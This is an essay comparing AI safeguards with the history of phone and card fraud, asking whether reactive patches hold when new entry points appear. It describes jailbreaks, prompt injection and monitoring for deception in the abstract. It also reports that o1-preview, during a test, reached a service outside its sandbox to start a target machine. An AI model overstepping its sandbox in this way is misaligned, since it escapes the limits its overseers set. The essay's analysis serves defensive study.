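# AI safeguards added in response to abuse, and how they fare at new entry points

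## Entry points, safeguards and the case against patching

AI safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using an AI system for harm, or to stop the system from acting harmfully on its own. They include refusals that developers train into the model, filters around the model, and rules about who may use it. An entry point is any route by which a person or program can make a system act, such as a phone line, a web checkout, a chat box, or a file that an AI agent reads. A safeguard usually covers only some entry points.

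Telephone companies, card issuers and mail providers faced this problem long before AI developers did. They often added protection where abuse had appeared, and the abuse often returned by another route. A reactive patch is a protection that someone adds after seeing abuse and fits to the route or method the abusers used. Displacement occurs when abuse moves to another route, target or method after the first is blocked.

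AI systems keep gaining entry points, so it matters whether their safeguards share the weakness. A chatbot has one obvious entry point, while an assistant that reads a company's mail, browses the web and runs code has many. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, point out that even letting a model take longer inputs has opened it to new attacks. Whether patching works also affects where developers should put their effort. If it does, they should get quicker at it, and if not, they should redesign their systems, which costs far more.

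### The path of a request

Most people use hosted models, which run on the developer's computers and answer over the internet. The developer can check a request at several points.

The first check is on the user's account, which determines which later checks apply to a request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model under two names in June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes the same arrangement.

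The next place for a safeguard is the input. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, has an input check that admits or rejects each request and an output check that releases or blocks each answer. Both follow rules in a configuration file outside the model, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse. When they flag a Fable 5 request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the flagged requests are harmless.

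A request that gets through reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. It is called universal if it works across most requests in a harm area.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can inspect that too. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that OpenAI did this for o1-preview before release and found that 0.38% of the model's recorded thoughts concerned intentional deception. The last things to check are the tool calls. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending mail or running code, and software can compare each action with a list of permissions before it happens. For agents, these inner checks matter more than the one on the final answer.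 *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, warns that a safe final response can create a false sense of security, because the agent's planning, memory or tool use may still be compromised.

Some attackers split an attack across many requests that each look harmless alone. Anthropic keeps records of all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days so that staff can look for such attacks across past requests.

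The reason for having so many checks is defence in depth, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines as layering defences so that one can stop what another lets through. But a layer helps only with traffic that passes through it.

### Other ways in

Several entry points bypass part of that path, or all of it.

Some developers sell fine-tuning, a service in which customers supply their own training examples and get back an altered copy of the model. Majumdar and Chavan cite findings that this can disrupt the model's earlier safety training. The filters may still be running on the altered copy, but it no longer has the same refusal behavior that the developer tested.

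Files and web pages are another entry point. They can contain prompt injections, which are pieces of text that an AI system follows as if they were instructions from its user. Checking the user's request doesn't stop them, because the user has asked for something ordinary, such as a summary of a document, and the injected text is in the document.

Downloaded weights are another entry point. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can download, run and alter those of an open-weight model. Such a model has no account check, and it has no filters unless the person running it installs some. The only safeguard included in the download is the model's trained refusals, which that person can remove with further training.

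The developers' own test systems are the entry point that outsiders think of least. Williams-King and colleagues describe a hacking exercise that OpenAI set for o1-preview, in which the target computer failed to start. The model searched the network, reached a management service outside its sandbox and started the target. The network was apparently isolated, and no harm followed. But safeguards built to catch ill-intentioned requests could not have caught this, because no customer was involved and nobody had made such a request.

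### "Penetrate and patch"

*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the complaint that patching cannot make a system secure to the time-sharing computers of the 1960s. Earlier machines ran one job after another. Time-sharing machines held several users' programs in memory at once, and the users worked at separate terminals where the operators could not see them. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share such machines. In February 1972 Major Roger Schell commissioned a panel led by James Anderson, a computer consultant, to study how to do this safely.

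The panel's answer, in Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, was that nobody could do it with the systems then on sale. Unless designers put security into a system from the start, "there is little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Patching known faults without a better technical foundation was "futile". The panel priced the alternatives per system:

| State of the system | Cost to the owner | Cost to break in |
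|---|---|---|
| Left as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts rebuilt | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigned from scratch | $10 million | blocked |

By these rough estimates, half a million dollars of patching raises the attacker's cost by $5,000. The $8,000 is three months of an analyst's time at $2,000 a month, plus $2,000 of computing. "Blocked" was a forecast about a kind of system that the panel was asking the Air Force to fund. The panel also briefly mentions a case that provides firmer evidence. After testers broke into one large system, its owner and manufacturer made more than 250 changes to it, which took 10 to 15 person-years. A second attempt to break in succeeded with less than a week of one person's work, compared with the three months the panel had estimated.

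Anderson's panel also foresaw new entry points. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes growing pressure to link separate computers into networks and warns that the seemingly "safe" exchanges between them hid the danger.

An early use of the phrase is in Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, which describes a "penetrate and patch treadmill" on which an organisation hires people to break in, fixes what they find, and starts again. New testers kept finding holes that earlier teams had missed. The fixes were likely to be flawed too, because competent people had left the original holes while working on a hard design problem. Schell's best example is Multics, which he thought had the best security design of any system his team had tested. Its manufacturer corrected every implementation flaw the team reported, but the team then broke into the new version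 through a flaw that the corrections had created.

Schell had a stake in the argument. The Air Force had just cancelled his programme to build a "security kernel", a small core of code that controls all access to information, and he wrote the article to argue for it. His cases are still hard to dismiss, because his team got into commercial systems, systems the government had repaired, and the strongest design available.

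Both the phrase "penetrate and patch" and the practice became common. Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, cite Microsoft's monthly "Patch Tuesday" as a routine form of it and ask whether AI developers intend to work the same way. They also give the example of MS-DOS, an operating system designed for single computers used in isolation, which became unsuitable once people connected those computers to networks. Two years earlier, Hendrycks and Mazeika had drawn a similar lesson for AI from the early internet protocols, whose designers had left security for later.

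### The argument applied to language models

The fullest statement of the case for AI comes from Williams-King and his co-authors Adam Oberman, Linh Le and Yoshua Bengio, in January 2025. Their target is safety fine-tuning, the training that gives a model its refusals. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text, and adds safety afterwards by training it on examples of forbidden requests and proper replies. Safety is therefore a retrofit.
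2. The model can act on far more inputs than any set of examples can cover, so gaps remain.
3. The developer's standing instructions and the user's words reach the model as one string of text, with no strict boundary between them. Anything a user types can work as a command.
4. Attacks are cheap and defences are dear. A new attack is just a new piece of text, and bloggers keep lists of working ones. A new defence takes research and retraining.
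5. A developer who patches each attack as it appears therefore stops that mechanism and leaves its neighbours. Attackers will go on winning until developers build safety in from the beginning.

The third step describes an old arrangement that telephone engineers call in-band signalling, in which a network sends its control signals over the same channel that carries the user's voice or data. The alternative, out-of-band signalling, uses a separate channel that users cannot reach.

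A good deal of the paper is analogy, and openly so. For the retrofit step the comparison is with the protocol by which the internet's networks tell one another where to send traffic. It has no built-in way to check that an announcement is true, and replacing it now would be very expensive. For the third step the comparison is with memory corruption, a class of software flaw that programmers fought for decades and that some newer programming languages simply rule out. These cases show that retrofits have gone badly elsewhere. They can't show that language models are the same kind of thing, and on one point they clearly aren't. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a comparison of AI testing with ordinary security testing, notes that AI is not yet locked into insecure foundations as the internet is, so redesign remains possible. (The same work is gloomier about patches: many of the best-known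 AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, where a software flaw often needs only a small change to the code.)

The direct evidence is thinner. One stock phrase could override the developer's instructions in OpenAI's models from September 2022 to July 2024. This mainly shows that OpenAI was slow to patch, not that its patch was narrow. A footnote adds more relevant evidence that attacks exploiting the same confusion continued after OpenAI's fix. Williams-King and colleagues also show two requests that OpenAI's models refused when put plainly but not when put in another form. These are single trials, and one of the two replies was close to gibberish. The suggested cause in the other case, a gap in the training examples, is an untested guess.

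The case against patching also draws on research into image classifiers, where about 9,000 papers produced no lasting defence against doctored images. The attackers in that research generally had the model's weights. Anyone attacking an open-weight model has them too, but people attacking a hosted model don't, so the precedent fits open-weight models much better.

The argument concerns refusals trained into the model, but hosted models now have other checks around them. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Williams-King and his co-authors accept that a secure layer on top of an insecure system can work. A classifier wrapped around a model looks rather like such a layer, though it too is added to a finished product.

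### Three claims

"Patching doesn't work" runs together three claims that can be true or false separately. The pessimistic thesis needs all of them.

**A patch protects only the route it was designed for.** Sender authentication, a set of technical checks that an email comes from the domain it names, does nothing about text messages. Recent evidence from ordinary software suggests that patches hold up poorly. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing programs, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one of those rounds, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the repair and got in again. The rounds were not independent trials, and outsiders can't usually read the filters on a hosted model, so the figure does not apply directly to those filters. A safeguard that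 stopped attacks its makers had never seen, or that held at an entry point they did not have in mind, would count against the claim that patches are this narrow.

**Abuse then moves to an unprotected route.** Laboratory tests are weak evidence for this claim about people's behaviour, because a tester's job is to keep trying, while a thief can give up. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, attackers weigh the cost of searching for a weakness against what they expect to gain, and a defender can spend enough to deter them altogether. The claim fails if total abuse drops by about as much as abuse on the patched route. Checking this requires figures for every route. A rise elsewhere is weak evidence by itself. For example, card-not-present fraud, in which thieves use stolen details online, by phone or by post and no machine reads the card, could have grown simply because people were shopping online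 more.

**New routes appear faster than developers cover them.** In the same model, take a fixed list of N possible attacks. Suppose that each round of testing has at least a chance ε of discovering each attack still open, that every discovery leads to a working repair, and that no later update undoes a repair. Then the chance that any attack is still open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero, so patching eventually closes them all. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of discovery, about 230 rounds bring this upper bound down to 1%. If the list keeps growing, the defender can still get to each attack eventually, but there may never be a time when every attack is covered.

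New entry points that launch with checks in place would be evidence against this third claim, as would a shrinking delay between a feature's launch and its protection. A system's design could also disprove the claim outright. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access by any route, and under default deny, it refuses anything not expressly allowed. Anderson's panel wanted much the same in 1972, a checking mechanism that programs could not tamper with or bypass and that was small enough to test completely. A system built that way would apply its existing checks to any new entry point.

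## Telephone fraud and the move of control signals off the voice line

The engineers who automated long-distance calling in the United States built no such check, so their switching equipment acted on any signal of the right pitch, whoever had produced it. From about 1961 into the 1980s, callers who could make the right sounds phoned around the world for free. The Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most of the country's telephones, spent years catching these callers one at a time. Meanwhile, it began moving the signals to a channel that callers could not reach, which eventually ended this kind of fraud but did not stop other kinds.

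### Giving orders by sound

A long-distance call travels over trunks, the lines that join one switching office to another and that many callers share. The offices at the two ends have to exchange signals about each trunk. Ritchie and Menard (1978), in *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, divide these into supervisory signals, which start and end a connection and report its state, and address signals, which give the number the caller wants. Early automatic equipment sent both as changes in a direct current. The long-haul systems of later decades could not pass direct current, so the engineers turned to tones. A call went roughly like this:

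1. While a trunk was idle, the equipment at each end sent a steady 2600 Hz tone along it, a high whistle that marked the line as free.
2. To start a call, the near office stopped its tone. The far office detected the change and got ready to receive a number.
3. The near office sent each digit as a pair of tones, drawn from a set of six between 700 and 1,700 Hz. Other pairs marked the beginning and end of the number.
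4. When the caller hung up, the near office put the 2600 Hz tone back on the trunk, and the far office dropped the connection.

This is in-band signalling. It needed no extra lines, and a number that arrived intact also proved that the circuit could carry a voice. But the equipment at the far office could not distinguish the near office's tones from a caller's. A caller could dial a toll-free number and play 2600 Hz into the mouthpiece. The far office treated the tone as the end of the call and its stopping as the start of a new one. It then connected the caller to whatever number they signalled with further tones. The billing equipment recorded only the original free call, as Kleinfield explained in *Captain Crunch’s secrets, or beating the phone system*, a 1978 New York Times story.

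The Bell System published the frequencies of its control tones in its own technical journal in November 1960. The next year it found the first device that imitated them. That device was blue, and all such devices came to be called "blue boxes". According to Kleinfield, the early ones were three times the size of a toaster, and later ones fitted inside a cigarette packet. One student sold them for $300 each. The tones had to be within 2% of the right pitch. Joe Engressia, a blind man with perfect pitch, could whistle the 2600 Hz tone so accurately that other people phoned him to have their boxes tuned.

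Telephone fraud also involved devices other than the blue box. *Fun with Dick and Jane*, an article by Gum and Oxford in AT&T's magazine from about 1978, also describes the black box, which let people call its owner for free. An interview printed with the article mentions the red box, which imitated the sound of coins dropping into a pay phone. Each device exploited a different signal, so a patch for the blue box's 2600 Hz tone would not have stopped the other two.

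### Catching callers one at a time

The Bell System began by measuring the problem. In the early 1960s, Bell Laboratories developed units that automatically tested trunks for signs of fraud, which produced statistics and some successful prosecutions. Gum and Oxford stress that privacy was a prime consideration from the start and that machines did the scanning. But according to Lapsley's history of the period, *Exploding the Phone*, one such programme, Greenstar, eventually tapped some 33 million calls and recorded 1.5 million of them.

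Searches of call records came next. Full Disclosure's *Death of the Blue Box* (1991) reprints testimony from a 1970s federal commission on wiretapping, in which a lawyer for the Central Telephone Company of Nevada described the process in Las Vegas. Computer printouts listed calls to toll-free numbers. People have little reason to talk to an airline's information desk for half an hour, so a call that long suggested that the caller had reached another number. The company then put a recorder on the line to confirm it, and the FBI got a search warrant.

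Between April and October 1973 the company gave the FBI about 32 telephone numbers. Five cases led to indictments. Federal prosecutors declined seven more, including one against a man whose home-made box was two and a half feet long and whose wife used it to call her mother in Miami once a week. Some searches found no box. One gambler worked from pay phones inside drugstores, where he could watch the doors, and agents had to follow him for days before they could arrest him in the act.

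The witnesses thought Las Vegas had been easy because the city was compact, its buildings were low, and the FBI already cared about its illegal gambling. Agents had to get through the door within minutes of a call. The FBI man who ran the searches, who had spent ten years in Chicago, thought that would be almost impossible in a big city. AT&T's lawyer agreed. His company had been involved in about a thousand cases over a decade, and conditions had been less favorable in most of them. One investigation involved 14 Bell companies and two companies outside the Bell system, and lasted from December 1971 to September 1972.

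Telephone companies could also fit a filter to a suspect's line to block the tone, but the suspect could still use a pay phone. In the AT&T magazine's interview, a convicted "phone phreak" (the name for these enthusiasts) claimed that the company already had equipment that would disable 95 to 98% of blue boxes if installed. He offered no evidence, and he had an interest in making the company look foolish.

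Prosecutions got the most publicity. Gum and Oxford report that in 1976 police arrested 160 users of the boxes, courts convicted 144 of them, and the authorities seized 168 blue boxes and 21 black ones. Possession alone was a crime in 35 states. The company publicised convictions as a matter of policy, including those of a millionaire financier and several actors. For 1977, Kleinfield reports 1,093 arrests and 879 convictions for toll fraud of every kind.

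It's hard to tell how much all this achieved, because nobody knew how much blue-boxing there was. AT&T put its losses from all toll fraud at about $27 million in 1977, or 0.15% of $18 billion in long-distance revenue. Gum and Oxford write that only about $1 million a year could be proved to involve electronic devices, though the real total might be many times higher. Ron Rosenbaum, whose 1971 article in *Esquire* made blue boxes famous, told Nieman Storyboard that an internal company memo had put the annual loss from phreaking at $50 million. With estimates that far apart, nobody could have told whether the arrests reduced blue-boxing. The safeguards also had known gaps. In 1978 parts of the network still had no monitoring, and callers who used pay phones and kept their calls short were hard to catch.

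Most of the $27 million came from people who gave the operator false credit card numbers or charged calls to a stranger's line, which required no tones or other electronics. According to Kleinfield, in late 1976 the authorities caught more than a hundred prisoners in a New York jail who had run up $100,000 of calls this way on the jail's pay phones, making about 200 calls a day.

### A separate channel

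Out-of-band signalling is older than the blue box. In a companion paper to Ritchie and Menard's overview, the Bell engineers C. A. Dahlbom and J. S. Ryan describe a mechanical system that the company first tried in 1922. It carried the signals for 30 trunks on a single telegraph circuit, and the company used it on trunks between New York and Philadelphia through the 1940s. It was never widely used because it was expensive to maintain and few routes were busy enough to justify it.

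Computers revived the idea of moving control signals off the voice line. By the early 1960s, Bell's engineers expected switching offices run by processors to take over the network, and processors could send each other messages over a data link. The system they built, Common Channel Interoffice Signaling, went into service between Madison and Chicago in May 1976. The office where a call started picked a free trunk and sent a message over the data link identifying the trunk and the number being called. Later messages reported when someone answered or hung up. One link could normally handle the signals for 1,500 trunks.

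The old tones traveled over the trunk, so their arrival also proved that the trunk worked. When the signals moved to a separate data link, the engineers had to replace that check. So the originating office puts a 2010 Hz test tone on the trunk, the far office loops it back, and the call goes ahead only if the tone returns at the right strength. A caller can still whistle into the trunk, but the equipment at the far end takes its instructions from the data link, which the caller can't reach from the voice line.

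This protection grew slowly at first, because a trunk could use the new signalling only if the offices at both ends had it. If half the offices were converted and trunks ran evenly between them, only about a quarter of the trunks would be safe. Bell planned to convert about 30 existing offices a year from 1977 to 1979, besides installing new ones, and Ritchie and Menard expected the system to cover about 80% of the trunks between long-distance offices by 1985. According to an internal Bell System manual, *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling Intertoll Signaling Links* (1978), blue-box fraud would be "reduced", but eliminating it completely would take a network with no old signalling left. That took until the late 1980s. In 1978 the undersea cables still used an international system with tones of 2400 and 2600 Hz on the voice circuit.

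The telephone case is a partial exception to the Anderson panel's warning about retrofits. Bell kept its trunks and many of its existing switches, and replaced only the mechanism that let callers control the network. This retrofit changed the system far more deeply than a filter or a monitor would have, and it worked against every device that relied on imitating the signals between offices, including devices not yet built. It did not stop the red box, which imitated coin sounds used in a different part of the system.

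### Why the Bell System made the change

According to one common account, the company moved control signals off the voice line mainly to stop wasting trunks, and fraud had little to do with it. The old method tied up a trunk for the 10 or 20 seconds it could take to set up a call, even if the line at the other end was busy.

The Bell papers support part of this. The internal manual notes that the new system is faster and detects a failed call before connecting a trunk, which gives "higher utilization of trunk groups". Ritchie and Menard list four problems with the old tones: they were slow, could express too few signals to allow new services, were open to interference and fraud, and needed costly equipment at both ends of every voice channel. But wasted trunks are not on that list, and more efficient use of the network comes last among the paper's expected benefits, after faster calls and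 services such as automated credit-card calling.

The planning method is even more telling, because it shows what the company was trying to maximise. In another paper from the same issue, P. K. Bohacek, A. L. Kalro and L. A. Tomko explain that the first aim was to save money on switching equipment. They found that the order in which they converted offices made little difference to that, so they chose a different aim. For each year their program picked the offices to convert so as to maximise

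Σ pₜxₜ

where pₜ is the number of trunks in group t, and xₜ is 1 if that group uses the new signalling and 0 if it doesn't. A limit on the number of conversions per year held the total down. The planners wanted as many connected trunks as possible because new services depended on them, and they expected those services to be worth far more than the equipment savings. Even so, the savings were large enough that it paid to convert some machines that the company meant to scrap two or three years later. Nothing in the formula gives extra weight to routes with a lot of fraud.

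So the common account is right that fraud was a side issue, but it picks out one benefit among several. It seems unlikely that AT&T was playing down fraud in a technical journal, since it was advertising its fraud convictions in the same year, and a provable loss of $1 million could hardly have justified the cost of rebuilding a national network. The company made the patches to stop fraud, but the real repair came with a modernisation it wanted anyway. An owner with no such commercial reason to rebuild a system may go on patching it for much longer.

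### Trusting the other carriers

Carriers around the world later adopted a common out-of-band system, Signalling System No. 7 (SS7). It keeps callers off the control channel but depends heavily on everyone on that channel being trustworthy. Miller and Lange (2026) explain in *Bad Connection*, a report from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, that SS7's designers intended it for a closed community of operators. SS7 does not authenticate the source of a message, check it for alterations, or encrypt it. When an operator's equipment receives a request for a subscriber's location, it has no built-in way to confirm the sender.

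That was tolerable while the community was small. More than a thousand mobile operators are now interconnected, along with many other businesses, such as companies that route text messages or look up numbers. Some of them sell their customers access to the network. An outsider can therefore buy or lease access, or break into an operator that already has it. EPIC (2024), a privacy group in Washington, told the US telecoms regulator that surveillance firms and hackers had used weaknesses in SS7 for espionage, fraud and identity theft.

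Miller and Lange traced two surveillance campaigns. In November 2024, someone used several 3G and 4G networks to try to locate a well-known company executive. In the second campaign, which they identified in early 2025, someone sent a text message with hidden commands for the SIM card in the victim's phone, to try to make the card report its location. The senders disguised themselves as legitimate operators, and some of the network addresses they used had turned up in similar activity for years. The Record, a security news site, reported that both campaigns exploited the same three telecom networks. The investigators could not name the culprits and caution that an operator whose address appears in an attack may have known nothing about it. In a newsletter that CyberScoop quotes, Ron Deibert, the Citizen Lab's director, calls the people behind such campaigns "ghost operators" because their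 messages blend into billions of normal ones.

The industry designed a better protocol, Diameter, which handles signalling for 4G and most 5G roaming. It supports encryption and authentication between operators, but Miller and Lange found that operators have largely failed to switch these protections on. Many phones register on 3G and 4G networks at the same time so that they can fall back from one to the other. An attacker with access to both SS7 and Diameter can switch between them, which helps where an operator's firewall does not monitor the two together. Abuse can therefore move to the route with weaker protection, and the old entry point stays open for compatibility. Schneier (2024) reported in *Maybe the Phone System Surveillance Vulnerabilities Will Be Fixed* that in March 2024 the regulator asked carriers what they were doing about both protocols and told them to list every known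 exploit since 2018.

SS7 surveillance is largely a different problem from blue box fraud. Phone phreaks wanted free calls, while the customers for SS7 surveillance want to know where people are, and there is no sign that the one group turned into the other. Separating the channels has kept callers out of the control channel for decades. But the design also relied on an assumption about who would have access to that channel, and the carriers themselves undermined it by letting more businesses in without adding checks on what those businesses sent.

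### The Port Authority Bus Terminal

Separate signalling also did not stop callers who used stolen card numbers. By the late 1980s, these callers had a marketplace at the Port Authority Bus Terminal in Manhattan. Bichler and Clarke describe what happened there in unusual detail in *Eliminating Pay Phone Toll Fraud at the Port Authority Bus Terminal*.

People who wanted to phone abroad went to the terminal and found a "hustler", who connected the call for a fraction of the normal price. Hustlers used different banks of phones for different countries, with China at one carousel and India at another. They got card numbers by watching or listening as travellers used them, or bought them from hackers through middlemen. Hustlers who were arrested were often back the next day. The terminal had 347 pay phones, against 210 at Grand Central and 96 at Pennsylvania Station, both of which had far more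 commuters. In April 1990 its phones took in $210,954, more than twice as much as those at LaGuardia and JFK airports combined.

A task force set up in 1990 hired consultants in public-space design, who surveyed more than 300 commuters. Most used the phones for short calls home or to the office, and either paid with coins or called collect. Hardly any had a reason to phone abroad. The consultants recommended removing some phones, moving others to supervised places, and restricting what the rest could do. They argued for making these changes together, because criminals who lost one source of income would look for another.

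By 31 December 1990 the terminal had blocked the prefixes for dialling abroad directly. The hustlers left but soon returned to the same phones. They had apparently found that they could still call abroad by first dialling the access code of a long-distance company such as AT&T or MCI. Federal rules meant to protect competition barred the terminal from blocking those codes. The block was a narrow patch because it covered only one way of dialling abroad.

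Management removed 90 phones over the following months, but fraud continued. Management also put gates in front of 110 of the worst phones outside rush hours. The gates were crude but very effective, and the terminal's phone revenue fell most steeply when they went up in early 1991. But they were ugly, staff had to take them down and put them back up every day, and they violated the terminal's contracts with the phone providers.

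The lasting solution began by chance, when the head of the task force heard that another Port Authority building, the World Trade Center, was about to get 48 programmable phones that logged every call, and had them sent to the bus terminal instead. John Gammino, a telecommunications consultant, went through the records and found calls at night and on weekends to businesses that were closed. Hustlers were dialling into these companies' private switchboards, which let travelling employees enter a code and make long-distance calls at the company's expense. They were also reaching the long-distance carriers through five-digit access codes, toll-free numbers and another set of special codes.

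Gammino's program targeted what these routes had in common. It refused international calls, whether or not the caller had gone through a carrier first, and it switched off the phone's keypad once a call had connected to a business number on its list. The switchboards, like the old trunks, took commands as tones on the voice line, so a caller without a working keypad could not send them a code. Interstate calls still worked, as the federal rules required. Some travellers now needed coins to reach voice mail or a pager at the listed numbers, but later surveys found few complaints.

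The terminal tried the program in March 1992 on 24 phones with a lot of suspected fraud and compared 12 days in February with 12 days in April. It then extended the program to every phone by June and removed the gates.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calls over 10 minutes on the 24 phones | 713 | 388 |
| Calls over 100 minutes on the 24 phones | 92 | 48 |
| Yearly net profit from all the terminal's pay phones | $2,556,458 (1990) | $748,183 (1994) |

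Long calls fell by nearly half. The comparison has no control group, and phones chosen for an unusually bad record may improve somewhat by chance, but police confirmed that the hustlers and their customers soon abandoned the test phones. During the trial they could have walked to another phone in the building, so the results for the whole terminal matter more. Tests in August 1992 found that some international calls were still getting through, but the 24 original phones connected none from July 1994 to March 1995, and the hustlers disappeared from the building.

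Bichler and Clarke think little of the fraud moved elsewhere. Phone revenue did not rise at the Port Authority's other sites. The World Trade Center also had programmable phones, and the airports were too far away for the fraud to be profitable. Phones around nearby Times Square had also been altered to prevent fraud. A search of newspapers from 1992 to 1995 found far fewer stories about toll fraud at the terminal, Grand Central and Pennsylvania Station, with only one about Pennsylvania Station in 1994. Several businesses had stopped their switchboards from accepting calls from the terminals.

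The revenue figures are decent evidence for the places they cover. The newspaper search is much weaker, since reporters lose interest in a story for many reasons, and neither source would show fraud that moved to private telephones or other parts of the city. Toll fraud in general continued, and a trade newsletter that Bichler and Clarke cite forecast about $3.8 billion of it for 1995. But the hustlers would have had difficulty finding another place with the terminal's shelter, food, hundreds of idle phones and a location that customers already knew. Some related crime may also have fallen, because people drawn to the phones had been snatching purses and mugging travellers. Bichler and Clarke mention a similar effect at Rikers Island, a New York jail, where a new phone system that blocked fraudulent calls halved the phone bill and also led to fewer fights between inmates.

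The phone companies had been little help. When the terminal wanted to extend Gammino's program, the provider objected that this would cost $350,000 and only move the crime elsewhere, but it agreed after pressure from higher up. Bichler and Clarke attribute this reluctance to the rules on who paid for fraud. The law limited the carriers' liability, and AT&T's contracts made business customers responsible for any breach of a switchboard on their own premises. Providers could pass their remaining losses on to customers through higher charges.

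The Port Authority also had a financial reason to do nothing, because the fraud brought in revenue. By 1994 the terminal's yearly profit from its phones was $1.8 million lower than in 1990, partly because so many phones had been removed. Bichler and Clarke conclude that the managers acted out of pride, because they were ashamed to be running such a notorious building.

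## Card fraud before and after the chip

Phone companies could tolerate toll fraud because other people paid for much of it, but card issuers, the banks that supply people's cards, paid for most of the fraud in shops themselves. By the mid-1990s they had a way to stop thieves copying cards, but it required shops to buy new terminals, which shops had little reason to do. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard gave them a reason by changing who paid for fraud.

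Card copying then fell steeply while card-not-present fraud grew. Much of the growth in online fraud came from shoppers moving online in the same years. Some thieves also moved online, which is the usual explanation for the growth.

### What a thief can copy

A magnetic stripe holds a fixed set of data, including the card number and expiry date, so anyone who reads it once has everything a stripe terminal needs from the card. Thieves hid small readers in cash machines and ticket machines, then wrote the data onto blank cards. King (2012), in *Chip-and-PIN*, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, notes that the equipment for this "skimming" was simple and cheap.

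A chip card produces something new for each payment. The common standard is EMV, named after Europay, MasterCard and Visa, which established it in 1994. It works roughly like this:

1. The issuer puts a secret key in the chip when it makes the card, and can work out the same key itself.
2. At the till, the terminal sends the chip the details of the purchase, including the amount and a fresh random number.
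3. The chip combines these with its key and a running count of its transactions to produce a short code, called a cryptogram. The key never leaves the chip.
4. The issuer repeats the calculation and approves the payment only if it gets the same code.

A thief who records the data a chip card sends during a purchase gets a code for a purchase that has already happened. To make a working copy of the chip, the thief would need the secret key stored in it.

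The cryptogram doesn't prove who is holding the card, so most countries added a PIN, which may reduce fraud considerably. On American debit cards in 2008, fraud cost 13 cents per $100 on payments with a signature and 3.5 cents on payments with a PIN. Britain had a special need for PINs because its terminals often approved payments without contacting the issuer. A chip can check a PIN without that contact. In 2004 card fraud cost Britain 14p per £100 of spending, nearly three times the estimated American rate.

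The chip doesn't protect purchases on a website. The customer types in the card number, the expiry date and perhaps the three digits printed on the card. These are the same for every purchase, so copied details work there much as they did at an old stripe reader. Issuers also left the stripe on chip cards so that customers could use them in places without chip terminals. Online checkouts and stripe readers were therefore open entry points from the start.

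### Changing who pays

Under the old rules, shops would have paid for most of the new equipment while the issuers got most of the savings. The networks' answer was the liability shift, a rule that moves the cost of fraud to the party that has not adopted a given protection. In Britain it took effect in July 2005. For a fraudulent payment in a shop that a chip terminal could have prevented, the change was this:

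| Customer's card | Shop's terminal | Who paid before | Who paid after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Either kind | Usually the issuer | Issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Usually the issuer | Shop |
| Chip | Chip | Usually the issuer | Issuer |

Suppose a terminal costs C, the shop will take V in card payments over the terminal's life, and thieves would take a fraction f of that through fraud that a chip reader stops. A shop that only wants to save money buys the terminal if

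C < s × f × V

where s is the share of those losses that falls on the shop. Before the shift s was close to zero, so almost no terminal was worth buying. For a shop without a chip terminal, the rule raised s to about 1 on payments with chip cards. The issuers also had a reason to hand out chip cards, because they still paid when the card had only a stripe.

By the end of August 2006, customers were using a PIN for 99.8% of British chip transactions. The roll-out was already gaining pace in 2004, so the rule did more to speed it up than to start it. The effect of such a rule is clearer in the United States, where no shop accepted chip cards in mid-2011. That year Visa set October 2015 as the date for its liability shift and offered to excuse shops that made enough use of chip terminals from a yearly security check, which cost the largest ones about $225,000. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a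 Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that about two-thirds of American storefronts later accepted chips, and that chip cards carried 97% of payment value. The remaining third may include many shops with so little fraud that a terminal still did not pay for itself.

In-person card fraud in the United States fell from 12.2 cents per $100 in 2015 to 9.3 cents in 2016. These figures cover all shops, including those without chip terminals, so the fall was probably steeper at shops that had them.

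Counterfeit losses did not fall right away in Australia because its cash machines switched to chips later than its shops. The networks shifted liability for shop payments in 2013 and 2014, but the industry gave cash machines until the end of 2016 to convert. Thieves kept using copied cards at the machines, and counterfeit losses rose after the shift. In 2017, after the deadline had passed, losses fell to their lowest level since the change to chips began.

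### British losses from 2004 to 2025

Britain has the longest detailed record. The figures below combine King's two papers with the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, which compiles it from data its members submit. The 2004 losses and the 2010 figure for card-not-present fraud are estimates calculated from the percentage changes that King gives.

| Losses on British cards (£ million) | 2004 | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 |
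|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | about 129 | 47.6 | 36.9 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | about 113 | 44.2 | 96.3 | 109.8 |
| Card-not-present | about 150 | about 226 | 432.3 | 423.5 |
| All card fraud | about 500 | 365.2 | 618.1 | 594.9 |
| Loss per £100 spent | 14p | 7.4p | 8.4p | 5.7p |

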